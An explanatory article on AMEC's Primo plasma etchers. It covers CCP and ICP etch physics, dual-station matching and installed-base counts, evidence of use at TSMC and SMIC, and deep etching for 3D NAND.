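# AMEC's Primo plasma etch tools in advanced logic and 3D NAND manufacturing

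## How the two kinds of Primo etcher work

Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China (AMEC) is a Shanghai company that makes machines for chip factories. Its main product is the Primo line of plasma etchers, which carve patterns into the silicon wafers on which chipmakers build chips. Etchers brought in about 9.8 billion of the company's 12.4 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, according to its annual report (中微公司, *2025 年年度报告*).

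Factories build chips layer by layer. They lay a film over the wafer, cover it with a mask that has openings in the desired pattern, and then etch the film, removing it wherever the mask is open. Liquid chemicals can do this, but they also remove film sideways under the mask, which ruins narrow features. Plasma etching instead uses reactive gas and ions from an electrically excited gas, and it can cut almost straight down.

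Chipmakers need more etching with each generation. For logic chips at the 14 nm node and below, the finest lines are too narrow for many lithography machines to print in one exposure. (A node is a named process generation, and the number no longer refers to a measurable width on the chip.) Factories then use multiple patterning, in which they repeat deposition and etching to split one printed line into several finer ones.

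### From gas to trench

To etch a silicon film with chlorine, for example, a robot arm first places the wafer on a chuck, a plate that holds it by electrostatic force and controls its temperature. Pumps reduce the chamber pressure to a tiny fraction of atmospheric pressure, and a small flow of chlorine enters. Radio-frequency power then accelerates the few free electrons in the gas. When these electrons hit chlorine molecules, some collisions split the molecule into highly reactive neutral atoms, and others knock off an electron and leave a positive ion. The resulting mixture of electrons, ions and neutral fragments is the plasma.

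Electrons are far lighter and faster than ions, so they reach the chamber's surfaces first and make them negative relative to the plasma. This creates a thin layer with a strong electric field, called the sheath, just above the wafer. The field accelerates ions that drift to the sheath's edge, and they hit the wafer nearly perpendicular to its surface. Without collisions, an ion gains energy equal to its charge times the voltage across the sheath, so a singly charged ion that crosses 500 volts gains 500 electronvolts.

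The neutral chlorine atoms come from all directions and stick to the silicon, but they react slowly on their own. Ions break bonds where they strike, which speeds up the reaction. Most of the ions hit the floor of a trench and very few hit its side walls, so the trench deepens much faster than it widens. The reaction turns silicon into silicon chlorides, which leave the surface as gas, and the pumps remove them.

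This last step affects the depth and width of the etched features. According to Applied Materials, an American maker of rival etchers, by-products that linger build up on the side walls and pinch off narrow openings, so narrow features come out shallower than wide ones. They also collect more thickly in isolated features than in crowded ones, so lines that should have the same width end up different.

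Engineers judge the result by several measures, including selectivity, aspect ratio and uniformity. Selectivity is how much faster the etch removes the target than it removes the mask or the layer beneath. If the etch removes 200 nm of the target a minute and 10 nm of the mask, selectivity is 20 to 1, and etching a hole 1,000 nm deep removes 50 nm of mask. Aspect ratio is depth divided by width, so if that hole is 50 nm wide, its aspect ratio is also 20 to 1. Uniformity is how similar the result is across the wafer. An etch that removes 102 nm at the centre and 98 nm at the edge is uniform to plus or minus 2%.

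These goals conflict. Ions that hit harder can reach the bottom of a deep hole, but they also wear away the mask and may damage whatever lies under the film. Engineers therefore want to control ion density, which largely determines how many ions arrive, separately from ion energy, which determines how hard each one hits. The two kinds of Primo chamber do this in different ways.

### Two plates: the Primo AD-RIE

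In a capacitively coupled plasma (CCP) chamber, the wafer lies on one of two parallel plates, and a radio-frequency voltage between the plates drives the plasma and pulls ions into the wafer. The drawback of a single power supply is that turning up the power to get more ions also makes each ion hit harder.

Using two frequencies gets round much of the problem. The sheath behaves roughly like a capacitor, so the voltage V that goes with a given current I is

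V = I / (2πfC)

where f is the frequency and C the capacitance of the sheath. If C stays the same, a current at 60 MHz needs only a thirtieth of the voltage that it needs at 2 MHz. High-frequency power therefore goes mainly into making plasma, and low-frequency power mainly into ion energy. (In a real chamber the sheath changes thickness as conditions change, so the factor of thirty is only a guide.)

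The Primo AD-RIE ("Advanced Decoupled Reactive Ion Etch") uses two power supplies to control plasma density and ion energy separately, which is what "decoupled" refers to. According to AMEC's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. Launches Second-Generation Etch Tool for 22nm and Beyond* (2011), it kept the 60 MHz supply of the earlier Primo D-RIE and added a second one, switchable from 2 to 13.5 MHz. The separation is incomplete in any such design, because both supplies feed the same plasma and the low-frequency one also makes some ions. The AD-RIE feeds gas through three zones and has two extra tuning gases, so engineers can even out the etch when the centre etches faster than the edge.

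CCP chambers suit dielectrics, which are insulating films such as silicon oxide and silicon nitride. Silicon and oxygen bond strongly, so it takes energetic ions to break them apart at a useful speed. The usual gases contain carbon and fluorine. The fluorine removes the silicon, the carbon removes the oxygen, and leftover carbon and fluorine form a thin polymer that shields the side walls and any bare silicon underneath. This polymer provides much of the selectivity.

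Later CCP models add other controls. The Primo SD-RIE can change the gap between its plates during an etch. According to AMEC's *2024 年年度报告* (2024 annual report), the adjustable gap is needed because some logic chips require a trench and the connecting hole below it to be made in one continuous etch, and the two work best with different plasma distributions. The Primo UD-RIE, which AMEC built for very deep holes in memory chips, drives its ions with a high-power supply at only 400 kHz. By the formula above, a given current corresponds to five times as much voltage at 400 kHz as at 2 MHz.

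### A coil: the Primo nanova

An inductively coupled plasma (ICP) chamber has a coil, usually outside an insulating window. Radio-frequency current in the coil produces a changing magnetic field, which produces an electric field that loops through the gas. Electrons gain energy as they circle and ionise a lot of gas, roughly 10 billion to a trillion ions per cubic centimetre, without a large voltage at the wafer.

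A second supply, connected to the chuck, sets the ion energy. For example, a research etcher at NIST, the US standards institute, has an inductive source of up to 2,000 watts and, separately, up to 600 watts of radio-frequency power (NIST, 2024). The tool is for etching silicon, and its gases include chlorine and hydrogen bromide.

AMEC's counterpart for factories is the Primo nanova, which AMEC (2018) presented as its first ICP etcher for high-volume production of memory and logic chips. The announcement describes a symmetric chamber with very fast pumping, which helps to clear by-products and draw gas evenly from all sides of the wafer. It also describes a chuck with several zones, each with its own temperature control. Temperature affects how reactions and deposits proceed on the wafer, so adjusting a zone's temperature changes the width of the lines there.

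The coil carries a high voltage as well as a current, and some of that voltage reaches the plasma through the window, as if the coil were one plate of a capacitor. This stray coupling raises the energy of the ions whenever the engineer turns up the coil to get more of them, which is the problem the coil was meant to solve. AMEC shaped the nanova's coil to keep the coupling low. Moov's *Primo nanova*, a listing on a resale site for chipmaking tools, gives the benefit as "more independent ion density and ion energy control". The physics supports that claim, but the wording is probably AMEC's own, and the listing doesn't include measurements of how independent the two become.

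ICP chambers produce dense plasma with low-energy ions, so they are the usual choice for etching silicon, metals and thin films, where high-energy ions would do more harm than good. The nanova's listed uses include cutting the trenches that isolate transistors from each other, shaping gates (the electrodes that switch transistors on and off), and etching spacers, the thin side walls used in multiple patterning.

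### Which Primo is which

An etcher's type depends on how the power that makes most of the plasma gets into the gas. CCP etchers apply this power between plates, while ICP etchers supply it through a coil. Voltage on the wafer's plate doesn't distinguish the two types, because ICP chambers have it too. The material being etched doesn't reliably distinguish them either. AMEC launched the nanova, an ICP tool, for conductor "and dielectric" etching, and Tom Ni, then head of its etch business, said that it could make deep vertical holes as well as shallow tapered features.

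中微公司's 2025 report divides the family along this line. The table gives the eight main models.

| Model | Plasma | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Primo D-RIE | CCP | First generation; two stations per chamber |
| Primo AD-RIE | CCP | Adds the switchable low-frequency supply |
| Primo SD-RIE | CCP | Two stations; plate gap adjustable during the etch |
| Primo HD-RIE | CCP | One station per chamber; a later version, the HD-RIEe, is for high precision and selectivity |
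| Primo UD-RIE | CCP | For very high aspect ratios in memory chips |
| Primo nanova | ICP | One station per chamber; silicon and thin films |
| Primo Twin-Star | ICP | Two stations per chamber; similar design to the nanova |
| Primo Menova | ICP | For metals |

A station is the place in a chamber that holds one wafer. The number of stations does not determine the type of plasma, and a single model name can cover both single-station and dual-station versions. *中微公司（688012）* (吴, 2024) includes a product map, taken from an AMEC results briefing, that lists the AD-RIE in both versions.

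The Twin-Star is a dual-station ICP tool, though it is sometimes mistaken for a dielectric CCP etcher because it etches dielectric films and has two stations per chamber, like the CCP models that established AMEC's reputation. AMEC (2021) introduced it as an addition to the ICP family, with a low-coupling coil, and described its design as "the same or similar" to the nanova's. AMEC intended it for etching thin conductive and dielectric films in logic and memory chips, and silicon trenches of various depths in power chips and image sensors. Evenly removing a few nanometres of oxide is a different job from etching a narrow hole through microns of it, and the energetic ions from a CCP chamber are useful for the deeper etch.

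### Two wafers in one chamber

Most etchers process one wafer per chamber. AMEC's dual-station design processes two side by side, and an AD-RIE can carry up to three of these chambers around a central robot, for up to six wafers at once. The two stations can share a chamber body and some of the equipment around it, so the factory gets more wafers per hour from each square metre of expensive floor space.

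It is less clear how much this saves. When AMEC launched the AD-RIE, it claimed 35 to 50% more output for the capital spent than "the industry standard", a total cost of ownership 20 to 40% lower, and a footprint at least 30% smaller than that of the largest competing system. It did not name the tools in the comparison. AMEC had not yet begun shipping the AD-RIE, so the figures cannot reflect its performance in a customer's factory. An advantage is plausible because shared hardware costs less, but the percentages are AMEC's own estimates.

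The drawback of sharing is that the stations may not etch identically. If one etches slightly faster, two wafers that went in together come out with different etch depths, and their chips may perform differently. A pumping port to one side of each wafer, a slightly worn part, or a small difference in power is enough to cause this. A chipmaker that has approved a process on one station needs the other to reproduce it.

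AMEC addressed this in the AD-RIE by giving each station its own control of radio-frequency uniformity and its own endpoint detection, which senses when the film has been etched away. Etching can then stop on one wafer while it continues on the other. The chamber can also run with a single wafer. For the Twin-Star, AMEC redesigned the chamber to reduce the effect of the pumping port. Moov's *Primo Twin-Star*, another resale listing, advertises "highly uniform and identical results" from the two stations.

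中微公司's 2025 report has a number for that. The best control of etch rate between the Twin-Star's stations has reached 0.2 ångström per minute, or 0.02 nm per minute, in etches of silicon oxide, silicon nitride and polysilicon films. Suppose one station removes film 0.02 nm a minute faster than the other. After five minutes the difference in depth is

0.02 nm per minute × 5 minutes = 0.1 nm

which is less than half the diameter of a silicon atom (AMEC puts that at 2.5 ångström, or 0.25 nm). A depth difference smaller than an atom sounds impossible, but the rate is an average over a very large number of atoms, and an average can fall between whole ones.

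The figure of 0.02 nm per minute measures how closely the etch rates of two stations match, not the smallest feature the tool can make. Even perfectly matched stations could both etch the edge of the wafer too fast or miss the target depth by the same amount. The figure is also the best result AMEC reports from its own measurements, so it does not establish how closely stations match in routine production.

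In company news from October 2026, *中微公司前三季营收首破百亿，净利暴涨超241%*, 杨 (2026) reported that AMEC's dual-station ICP technology had reached "0.2 nm", a single-atom level, rather than the 0.02 nm in the annual report. A simple typing error, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit for 0.2 ångström, is less likely because each number fits the comparison given with it. 杨 equated 0.2 nm with one 300,000th of the width of a hair, which implies a hair of 60 microns. In the annual report, 0.02 nm was one part in 3.5 to 5 million, which implies 70 to 100 microns.

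More importantly, the newer figure, 0.2 nm, has no "per minute", and AMEC does not say what it measures. It could be a depth, a variation in line width or a looser way of saying "about one atom". *1Q25 业绩* (王, 2025), a broker's note on an AMEC results meeting, gives a third number, 0.12 nm, for the uniformity of line width on AMEC's ICP tools, and separately gives 0.02 nm for the Twin-Star's precision. So the 0.2 nm figure neither shows that matching between stations has become ten times worse nor corrects the earlier figure. Only the 0.02 nm per minute has a clear meaning until AMEC states what the newer figure measures.

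### Counting stations

AMEC counts its installed base in stations too. By the end of 2025 it had installed more than 5,000 CCP stations and 1,800 ICP stations, up from more than 4,000 and 1,025 a year earlier. The ICP line is younger and growing faster. It is unclear whether CCP shipments rose in 2025, because AMEC gave only minimum figures of more than 1,200 stations shipped in 2024 and more than 1,000 in 2025, though it called 2025 a year of continued rapid growth.

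杨 reported that AMEC had more than 9,300 stations in production on over 220 lines in China and abroad by the end of September 2026. That total covers all of AMEC's equipment, including machines that deposit films, so it is not a count of etchers. It also mixes different kinds of units, since the Prismo A7, one of AMEC's deposition machines for LED makers, processes 34 small wafers together in a single chamber.

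A machine can hold several stations, so AMEC's station count is also higher than its machine count. A full AD-RIE has six stations in three chambers, and a full nanova has six stations in six chambers. Silicon Semiconductor's *New Tool Integrates Dielectric Etch and Photoresist Strip Chambers* describes the Primo iDEA, a CCP tool that combines four etch stations with two that strip off the used mask. If every etcher held six etch stations, the 6,800 stations of late 2025 would amount to about 1,130 machines. The true number is probably higher, because customers can buy machines with fewer stations, but AMEC's station counts alone are not enough to calculate it.

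The unit tends to change when other sources repeat AMEC's figures. In August 2026, 中微公司's *2026 年半年度业绩预告的自愿性披露公告* (2026), an earnings notice, put the total at more than 8,800 stations (反应台) at the end of June. China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026) called the same 8,800 "process chambers", which would be right only if every chamber held one wafer. AMEC does count chambers in its 2025 sales table, which lists 1,240 sold across all types of equipment. That year it shipped more than 1,000 CCP stations and added 775 ICP stations. Dual-station chambers account for some of the gap between the chamber and station counts, and some of it may be timing, since a machine can ship in one year and be recorded as a sale in the next.

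## Use in advanced logic: TSMC's qualification and SMIC's production

Before using an etcher to make chips for sale, a chipmaker has to qualify it, which means approving it for a particular process step at a particular factory, or fab, after tests on the chipmaker's own wafers. Engineers run the step on the new machine, measure the depth, width and defects of the etched features, and check that the same share of finished chips work as before. An etcher qualified to open contact holes may still fail at shaping gates, and another fab will normally repeat the tests even if it runs the same process.

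News reports often treat other events as equivalent, so the table lists them separately. Its first four examples come from AMEC's 2025 report.

| Event | What it establishes | AMEC example |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | The customer has a machine and is testing it | The Primo Halona, which etches the rim of the wafer, went to a Chinese logic chipmaker in 2025 |
| Qualification | The machine passed for at least one step | A CCP etcher for logic below 7 nm passed customer validation |
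| Repeat order | The customer wanted more machines after using the first | The nanova LUX-Cryo passed certification and won repeat orders |
| Volume production | The machine etches wafers that become products | An ICP etcher for 5 to 3 nm logic runs some production steps |
| Large share of a line | The machine does much of the fab's etching | No known figure for AMEC at TSMC or SMIC |

A machine can be at several of these stages at once because customers approve it separately for each process step. The ICP etcher for 5 to 3 nm logic is already a customer's baseline tool for some steps, which usually means that the customer defined those steps on that machine and any rival machine has to match its results. Customers are still testing it for other steps.

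For the same reason, "a 5 nm etcher" strictly means only a tool that suits at least one etch in a 5 nm process. Such a process includes many etches, which isolate transistors, shape gates, form spacers, open contact holes and cut trenches for wiring. They differ in material, depth and tolerance for damage, and no single chamber suits them all.

AMEC itself claims to have kept up with newer nodes, but it doesn't claim to do most of the etching at any of them. In April 2021 its chairman, Gerald Yin, said that a leading international customer used its etchers for "several key steps" at 5 nm and below, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese firm says its high-end etching equipment already used* (2021). AMEC's 2025 annual report has almost the same phrase for 3 nm and below.

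### TSMC's use of AMEC etchers

TSMC of Taiwan is the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other firms). In December 2018, AMEC announced that TSMC had verified its 5 nm plasma etchers (Li, *AMEC 5nm plasma etching tools verified by TSMC*). Accounts of the announcement at the time also listed AMEC as a supplier for TSMC's 28, 10 and 7 nm processes.

The news of the verification came from AMEC itself, and public accounts don't name the process steps. "Verified" could mean that TSMC had qualified the tools for a step, or only that they had passed an earlier round of tests. It could not mean that the tools were already used in volume production, because TSMC did not start making 5 nm chips in volume until 2020.

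In 2021 Yin went further and said the tools were on a customer's production lines, but did not name the customer. CnTechPost pointed out that only TSMC and Samsung could mass-produce 5 nm chips at the time. That and the 2018 announcement make TSMC the likely customer.

In August 2025, Nikkei Asia provided evidence from outside AMEC. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that TSMC's earlier advanced lines had included AMEC etchers, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eliminates Chinese Equipment Use in 2nm Production* (2025). TSMC declined to specify its equipment suppliers, according to Taiwan News's account of the same report. TSMC has therefore very likely used AMEC etchers in advanced production, but the steps and the number of machines remain unknown.

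### Exclusion from the 2 nm lines

Nikkei reported that TSMC was keeping Chinese tools out of its new 2 nm lines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly cuts Chinese chipmaking tools from 2nm fabs* adds that TSMC had chosen to qualify only Japanese, American and European tools there. These accounts all retell Nikkei's report, so their agreement does not independently confirm the exclusion.

About a year earlier, according to Taiwan News, TSMC had looked into removing Chinese tools from its 3 nm lines, which had been in mass production since 2022. Replacing a qualified tool is slow and can lower yield, the share of chips that work. Even a good replacement etches slightly different trenches, and engineers have tuned the later steps to the old ones. Production at 2 nm was just starting, so TSMC could leave Chinese tools out from the beginning. The difficulty of replacing qualified tools thus protected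 AMEC's position at 3 nm, but it will also make it hard for AMEC to enter the 2 nm lines later.

The exclusion was reportedly political. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona with federal support. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would bar companies that receive US chip subsidies or tax credits from buying certain tools from "foreign entities of concern", which the industry takes to include Chinese toolmakers. The ban would also cover those entities' subsidiaries, so a Chinese toolmaker could not avoid it by selling through a foreign branch.

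Neither chamber of Congress has passed the bill. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 20 November 2025, and a subcommittee amended it and sent it to the full committee by voice vote on 1 September 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip EQUIP Act* (2025). Senators introduced their version on 2 December 2025, according to AIP's *Chip Equipment Quality, Usefulness, and Integrity Protection (Chip EQUIP) Act of 2025* (2025). If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

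Congress could attach the Chip EQUIP Act to the annual defence act, which nearly always passes. But *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the three chip bills congressional leaders have agreed to attach are export controls. The Chip EQUIP Act restricts purchases, so it does not appear to be one of them. If Nikkei's sources were right, TSMC changed its suppliers in response to a rule that did not exist in August 2025 and still does not exist.

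### AMEC's claim of sales beyond 3 nm

In its annual report, published in March 2026, AMEC said it had made batch sales of its CCP etchers for overseas 3 nm lines and for the next generation of lines.

AMEC's claim about 3 nm is consistent with Nikkei's report, because TSMC had apparently kept its qualified Chinese tools at that node. The claim about more advanced lines is harder to reconcile with TSMC's exclusion of Chinese tools, but it can still be true. AMEC doesn't name the customer, and Samsung and Intel also have processes beyond 3 nm. TSMC could also have bought machines for development before it decided to exclude them from production. The two accounts would conflict only if AMEC meant current sales to TSMC's 2 nm production lines.

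AMEC's sales figures suggest that this business is small. Sales in Taiwan fell 32% in 2025 to 215 million yuan, less than 2% of revenue. Sales elsewhere outside mainland China fell 22% to 111 million yuan. These totals cover all customers and products, including spare parts.

A rough calculation shows how few machines that could be. In 2025 AMEC sold 1,240 chambers of equipment of all types for about 10.5 billion yuan:

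10,527 million yuan ÷ 1,240 chambers ≈ 8.5 million yuan per chamber

At that average price, the Taiwanese sales would equal about 25 chambers. The number of etch chambers was probably lower, since some of the revenue came from parts and advanced etchers may cost more than the average machine. Twenty-five chambers could reasonably count as a batch, but a large advanced fab has hundreds. The drop in sales is only weak evidence that TSMC was buying less, because AMEC has other customers in Taiwan and chipmakers' equipment orders vary a lot from year to year.

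### The Nanjing order

In January 2026, a report appeared to contradict the exclusion. TrendForce's *China's Etching Tool Giant AMEC Flags Up to 35% Profit Growth* (2026) states that the Chinese trade site ijiwei cited industry sources who said TSMC's Nanjing fab had ordered 5 nm dielectric etchers from AMEC for delivery in the first quarter of 2026.

The Nanjing fab runs 28 nm processes and a 16 nm family, which are several generations older than 5 nm. So if the report is accurate, "5 nm" must describe the class of machine and not the chips it will help to make there. A tool that can do a demanding dielectric etch at 5 nm can probably also do an easier one at 16 nm, though the Nanjing fab would still have to qualify it for that step.

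An order for Nanjing is plausible and compatible with the exclusion at 2 nm. Nikkei's sources said TSMC was trying to rely less on Chinese materials in Taiwan and the United States, but they distinguished those operations from the ones in China, where Taiwan News said TSMC was likely to work more closely with local suppliers. However, the evidence for the order is a second-hand account of unnamed sources, and the order would not show that TSMC had qualified the tools for a 5 nm step.

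### Why SMIC needs more etching

SMIC, mainland China's largest foundry, needs AMEC more than TSMC does. In December 2020 the United States barred SMIC from buying advanced equipment for making chips at 10 nm or below, according to South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip veteran calls working for China’s top foundry SMIC a ‘foolish’*. SMIC also lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints patterns with 13.5 nm light, so it has to use 193 nm deep ultraviolet light.

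A longer wavelength prints coarser lines. The smallest pitch, which is the distance from one line to the same point on the next, is roughly

pitch = 2 × k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k describes how hard the chipmaker pushes the process. For a single exposure k cannot fall below 0.25. With a wavelength of 193 nm, an NA of 1.35 and a demanding k of 0.28, the pitch is about 80 nm. The finest wiring in a 7 nm process needs a pitch of about 40 nm, and a 5 nm process needs about 30 nm.

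Self-aligned quadruple patterning can turn an 80 nm pitch into a 20 nm one. It does this by coating the sides of temporary lines, called mandrels, and keeping the coating. Each mandrel has two sides, so the number of lines doubles each time. With suitable widths, the etches are:

1. Etch the printed pattern into a first sacrificial layer. This leaves mandrels 30 nm wide that repeat every 80 nm.
2. Coat everything with 10 nm of another material, then etch straight down. The coating comes off the tops and floors but stays on the side walls as spacers.
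3. Etch away the mandrels. The spacers now stand alone, 10 nm wide, every 40 nm.
4. Etch the spacer pattern into a second sacrificial layer, to make new mandrels 10 nm wide at the same 40 nm pitch.
5. Coat these with 10 nm of material and etch straight down again.
6. Etch away the second mandrels. The remaining spacers are 10 nm wide and repeat every 20 nm.
7. Etch this final pattern into the layer below.

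That makes seven etches, compared with one when a single exposure is fine enough. Each doubling adds three in this simplified scheme, so stopping at 40 nm would take four. Real processes need more, for example to cut the long lines into separate pieces. The number of machines doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of etches, because etches take different lengths of time and one chamber can sometimes do several in a row.

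The etches also have to be more accurate. If the first mandrels come out 32 nm wide instead of 30, the spacers on either side of each mandrel are 2 nm too far apart, and the gaps between the final lines, which should all be 10 nm, are 10, 12, 10 and 8 nm. A 2 nm error in a wide temporary line therefore makes some of the finished gaps 20% too wide or too narrow. This is one reason an etcher that works well in a demonstration can still fail qualification.

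According to TrendForce's *China’s AMEC Reportedly Saw Plasma Etching Grow at 50% CAGR* (2025), Yin has said that double or multiple patterning can reach 5 nm without EUV, but that 3 nm remains uncertain. His company sells the machines that the extra steps require, but his 5 nm claim is consistent with the geometry, since a 20 nm pitch is finer than that node needs. Each added step is another chance for error, so the process may still yield too few working chips to be affordable.

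### What is known about SMIC's use

The most direct evidence comes from SMIC's founder, Zhang Rujing (Richard Chang), who no longer runs the company. In May 2026 he told the state broadcaster CCTV that SMIC had bought at least 800 machines from AMEC, according to TrendForce's *China’s AMEC Reportedly Produces Some of the Most Advanced Etching Tools* (2026).

Zhang is well placed to know about SMIC's early purchases, but he was also promoting Chinese equipment. He and Yin appeared on the programme together to urge Chinese chipmakers to give domestic tools more trial time on production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*. Days earlier, Chinese industry figures had said that the next three to five years would decide whether domestic tools could progress from working prototypes to machines with the yield, speed and reliability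 needed for volume production. They meant Chinese tools in general, and AMEC's etchers are further along than many of the others.

The figure of 800 is surprisingly high. It would be around 70% of the etchers AMEC had installed by the end of 2025 if each had six stations, and a smaller share if many had fewer. Zhang may have been counting chambers or stations instead of etchers, or including other kinds of AMEC equipment.

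Zhang did not give nodes or process steps in the remarks that TrendForce relayed. AMEC's 2025 report says its tools have entered volume production for critical etches in the middle part of advanced logic manufacturing, where factories make the contacts between transistors and the wiring above. The report does not name the customers, but few companies in mainland China make advanced logic chips, so SMIC is an obvious candidate. The report also lists two anonymous customers that accounted for 40% and 19% of AMEC's 2025 sales. Either could be SMIC, but AMEC's memory customers also buy many etchers.

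If SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors on a 7 nm process, as analysts widely believe, it probably uses AMEC etchers to make them, since it seems to own many of these machines and the process involves a lot of etching. However, SMIC also runs many older processes and owns foreign etchers, so its AMEC machines could be mostly in other fabs or on less critical steps. No public evidence ties a particular Primo model to a step in making an Ascend chip.

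The evidence for 5 nm is weaker still. In June 2025, TrendForce described SMIC's 5 nm production with Huawei as a market rumour. Yin's comment that the node was feasible did not confirm that SMIC had reached it.

### Gate-all-around transistors and the Primo Domingo

TSMC's 2 nm process is its first to use gate-all-around transistors. The channel is the strip of silicon that carries a transistor's current, and in this design the gate surrounds it on every side, whereas in the previous design the gate covers only three. This gives the gate better control over the current but creates a new problem for etching.

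To make these transistors, a factory stacks alternating thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts the stack into narrow strips. It then etches away the silicon-germanium from the sides, which leaves silicon sheets held at their ends with empty space between them, and fills that space with gate material. Ions that travel straight down cannot reach under the sheets, so the factory needs an etch that works sideways and removes silicon-germanium while leaving almost all the silicon.

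AMEC's Primo Domingo is for this kind of work. It is a gas-phase etcher, so it belongs to neither the CCP nor the ICP family. According to IT之家's *中微公司 Primo Domingo 全球首台付运，面向 GAA 与 3D DRAM 高选择性刻蚀* (2026), it has a symmetric chamber, gas controls close to the chamber so that gas can be pulsed quickly, and corrosion-resistant pipes and coatings to withstand very reactive gases. AMEC also intends it for 3D NAND and future memory chips with stacked cells.

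AMEC reports a selectivity of more than 700 to 1 between silicon-germanium and silicon in laboratory tests. Suppose the sheets are 50 nm wide and the gas enters from both sides, so that it has to remove 25 nm of silicon-germanium from each. At 700 to 1, the silicon surface exposed for the whole etch would lose

25 nm ÷ 700 ≈ 0.04 nm

At 50 to 1 it would lose 0.5 nm. A 5 nm thick sheet exposed above and below would then lose a fifth of its thickness near its edges and less towards the middle, which would change the transistor's behaviour.

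AMEC launched the Domingo in March 2026 and announced on 22 October that it had shipped the first one to an unnamed Chinese customer that develops and makes chips. The machine is now at the trial stage, in which the customer has to test the etch on its own wafers and may approve the machine for a step, ask AMEC for changes or reject it. IT之家 notes that the selectivity figure still needs confirmation in a customer's volume production.

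## Deep etching for 3D NAND and the replacement of Lam and Tokyo Electron tools

Advanced logic chips need many shallow, precise etches, while NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives, depends more on a few very deep ones. NAND makers used to add capacity by shrinking the memory cells, but they now stack them in layers, a design called 3D NAND.

### One hole through the whole stack

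To build the stack, a factory deposits alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, one pair for each layer of cells. It then etches narrow holes through the stack and lines each one with charge-storing films and a thin silicon channel. Later it replaces the nitride with tungsten, which forms the gates. Each hole becomes a vertical string of cells, so a hole that stops short ruins the string, and one that is too wide at one level changes the cell there.

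Etching also cuts deep trenches that divide the stack into blocks and let in the chemical that removes the nitride. At the edge of the stack, it forms a staircase that exposes each layer for its own electrical contact. In a broker's report on AMEC, *刻蚀设备优势明显，产品进一步多元化，首予买入*, 王 and 童 (2025) estimate that each extra layer adds at least two depositions and two etches. Lithography matters less because stacking adds capacity without finer lines. That helped China's largest NAND maker, Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), reach 232 layers in 2022 despite the country's weakness in lithography.

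The difficulty of the deep etch depends mainly on the aspect ratio. For a hole 100 nm wide:

6,000 nm deep ÷ 100 nm wide = 60, or 60:1

9,000 nm deep ÷ 100 nm wide = 90, or 90:1

If each oxide-nitride pair is 50 nm thick, the 60:1 hole passes through 120 layers and the 90:1 hole through 180. Chipmakers can add more layers by building the chip in decks. They etch one stack, build another on top and etch again, aligning the new holes with the old. A 300-layer chip therefore needs three decks at 60:1 but only two at 90:1. Using one fewer deck eliminates a deep etch and a chance of misalignment. *半导体设备2025年报&2026年一季报总结* (周 and 李, 2026) describes the industry's move towards 400 layers and beyond, which will make this reduction more important.

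### What goes wrong in a deep hole

The etch slows down as the hole deepens. Gas molecules bounce from wall to wall and most of them leave the way they came. For a long round hole whose walls neither absorb the gas nor react with it, the fraction that gets through is roughly

4 ÷ (3 × aspect ratio)

which is 2.2% at 60:1 and 1.5% at 90:1. By-products have to escape through the same narrow passage.

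The hole also loses its shape. Ions that arrive slightly off vertical hit the side wall and widen the hole partway down, a defect called bowing. Uneven deposits or electric charge near the opening can push ions to one side, so the hole twists away from its intended path and may miss the contact below or break into its neighbour.

The etch also wears away the mask. At a selectivity of 6 to 1, a 6 µm etch consumes 1 µm of mask and a 9 µm etch consumes 1.5 µm. A thicker mask only partly solves the problem, because it deepens the opening that ions must travel through and so raises the effective aspect ratio.

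High ion energy helps with direction. An ion enters the sheath with a little sideways motion, and the sheath's field adds only downward motion. Its angle from vertical, θ, follows from the two energies:

tan θ = √(sideways energy ÷ downward energy)

A 500-electronvolt ion with 0.05 electronvolts of sideways energy travels about 0.6° off vertical, and a 5,000-electronvolt ion with the same sideways energy travels about 0.2° off. To reach the bottom of a 60:1 hole without touching the wall, an ion entering at the centre can be at most 0.5° off vertical. At 90:1, the limit is 0.3°. In both holes, the faster ion reaches the bottom but the slower one hits the wall. The Primo UD-RIE, AMEC's CCP etcher for very deep features, therefore has a powerful low-frequency supply to produce faster ions, although they wear the mask more.

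Keeping the wafer very cold improves the etch chemistry. Reactive gases such as hydrogen fluoride stay longer on a cold surface, so more gas is present when an ion strikes. Cold also slows unwanted reactions on the side walls, so the etch needs less protective fluorocarbon polymer, which reduces clogging at the top of the hole. However, the machine must keep the wafer tens of degrees below zero while energetic ions heat it.

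### The UD-RIE's record

AMEC developed its 60:1 etcher in 2021, according to 王 and 童. AMEC says in its 2025 report that the UD-RIE reached large-scale production of very deep holes in 2024 and very deep trenches in 2025. It also calls its 60:1 dielectric etcher standard equipment in China.

The size of the fleet comes from a broker. 胡, 叶 and colleagues (2026), in *高端刻蚀设备全面导入，先进膜薄运付量快速增长*, put more than 300 "reactors" in stable production by early May 2026, most likely meaning stations. That is a substantial number. Suppose each deep etch takes an hour and a station runs 85% of the time. A station then does 612 etches in a 30-day month:

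300 stations × 612 etches ≈ 184,000 etches a month

If every wafer needs three such etches, two for holes and one for trenches, the fleet could process about 61,000 wafers a month, the output of a large memory fab. This estimate relies on an assumed etch time, and the machines may belong to several customers, but 300 stations are too many for a trial.

AMEC said in the same annual report that it had finished laboratory development of a successor. The new machine has a redesigned chamber for corrosive gases and very low temperatures. It uses much less fluorocarbon gas and etches more efficiently than the UD-RIE, though AMEC does not say by how much. The 90:1 figure comes from brokers. 胡 and colleagues reported in May that the machine had gone to a customer for testing. In November, 中财网's *中微公司高深宽比刻蚀突破 DRAM订单加速放量* (2026), a digest that draws on broker research, reported that it had passed.

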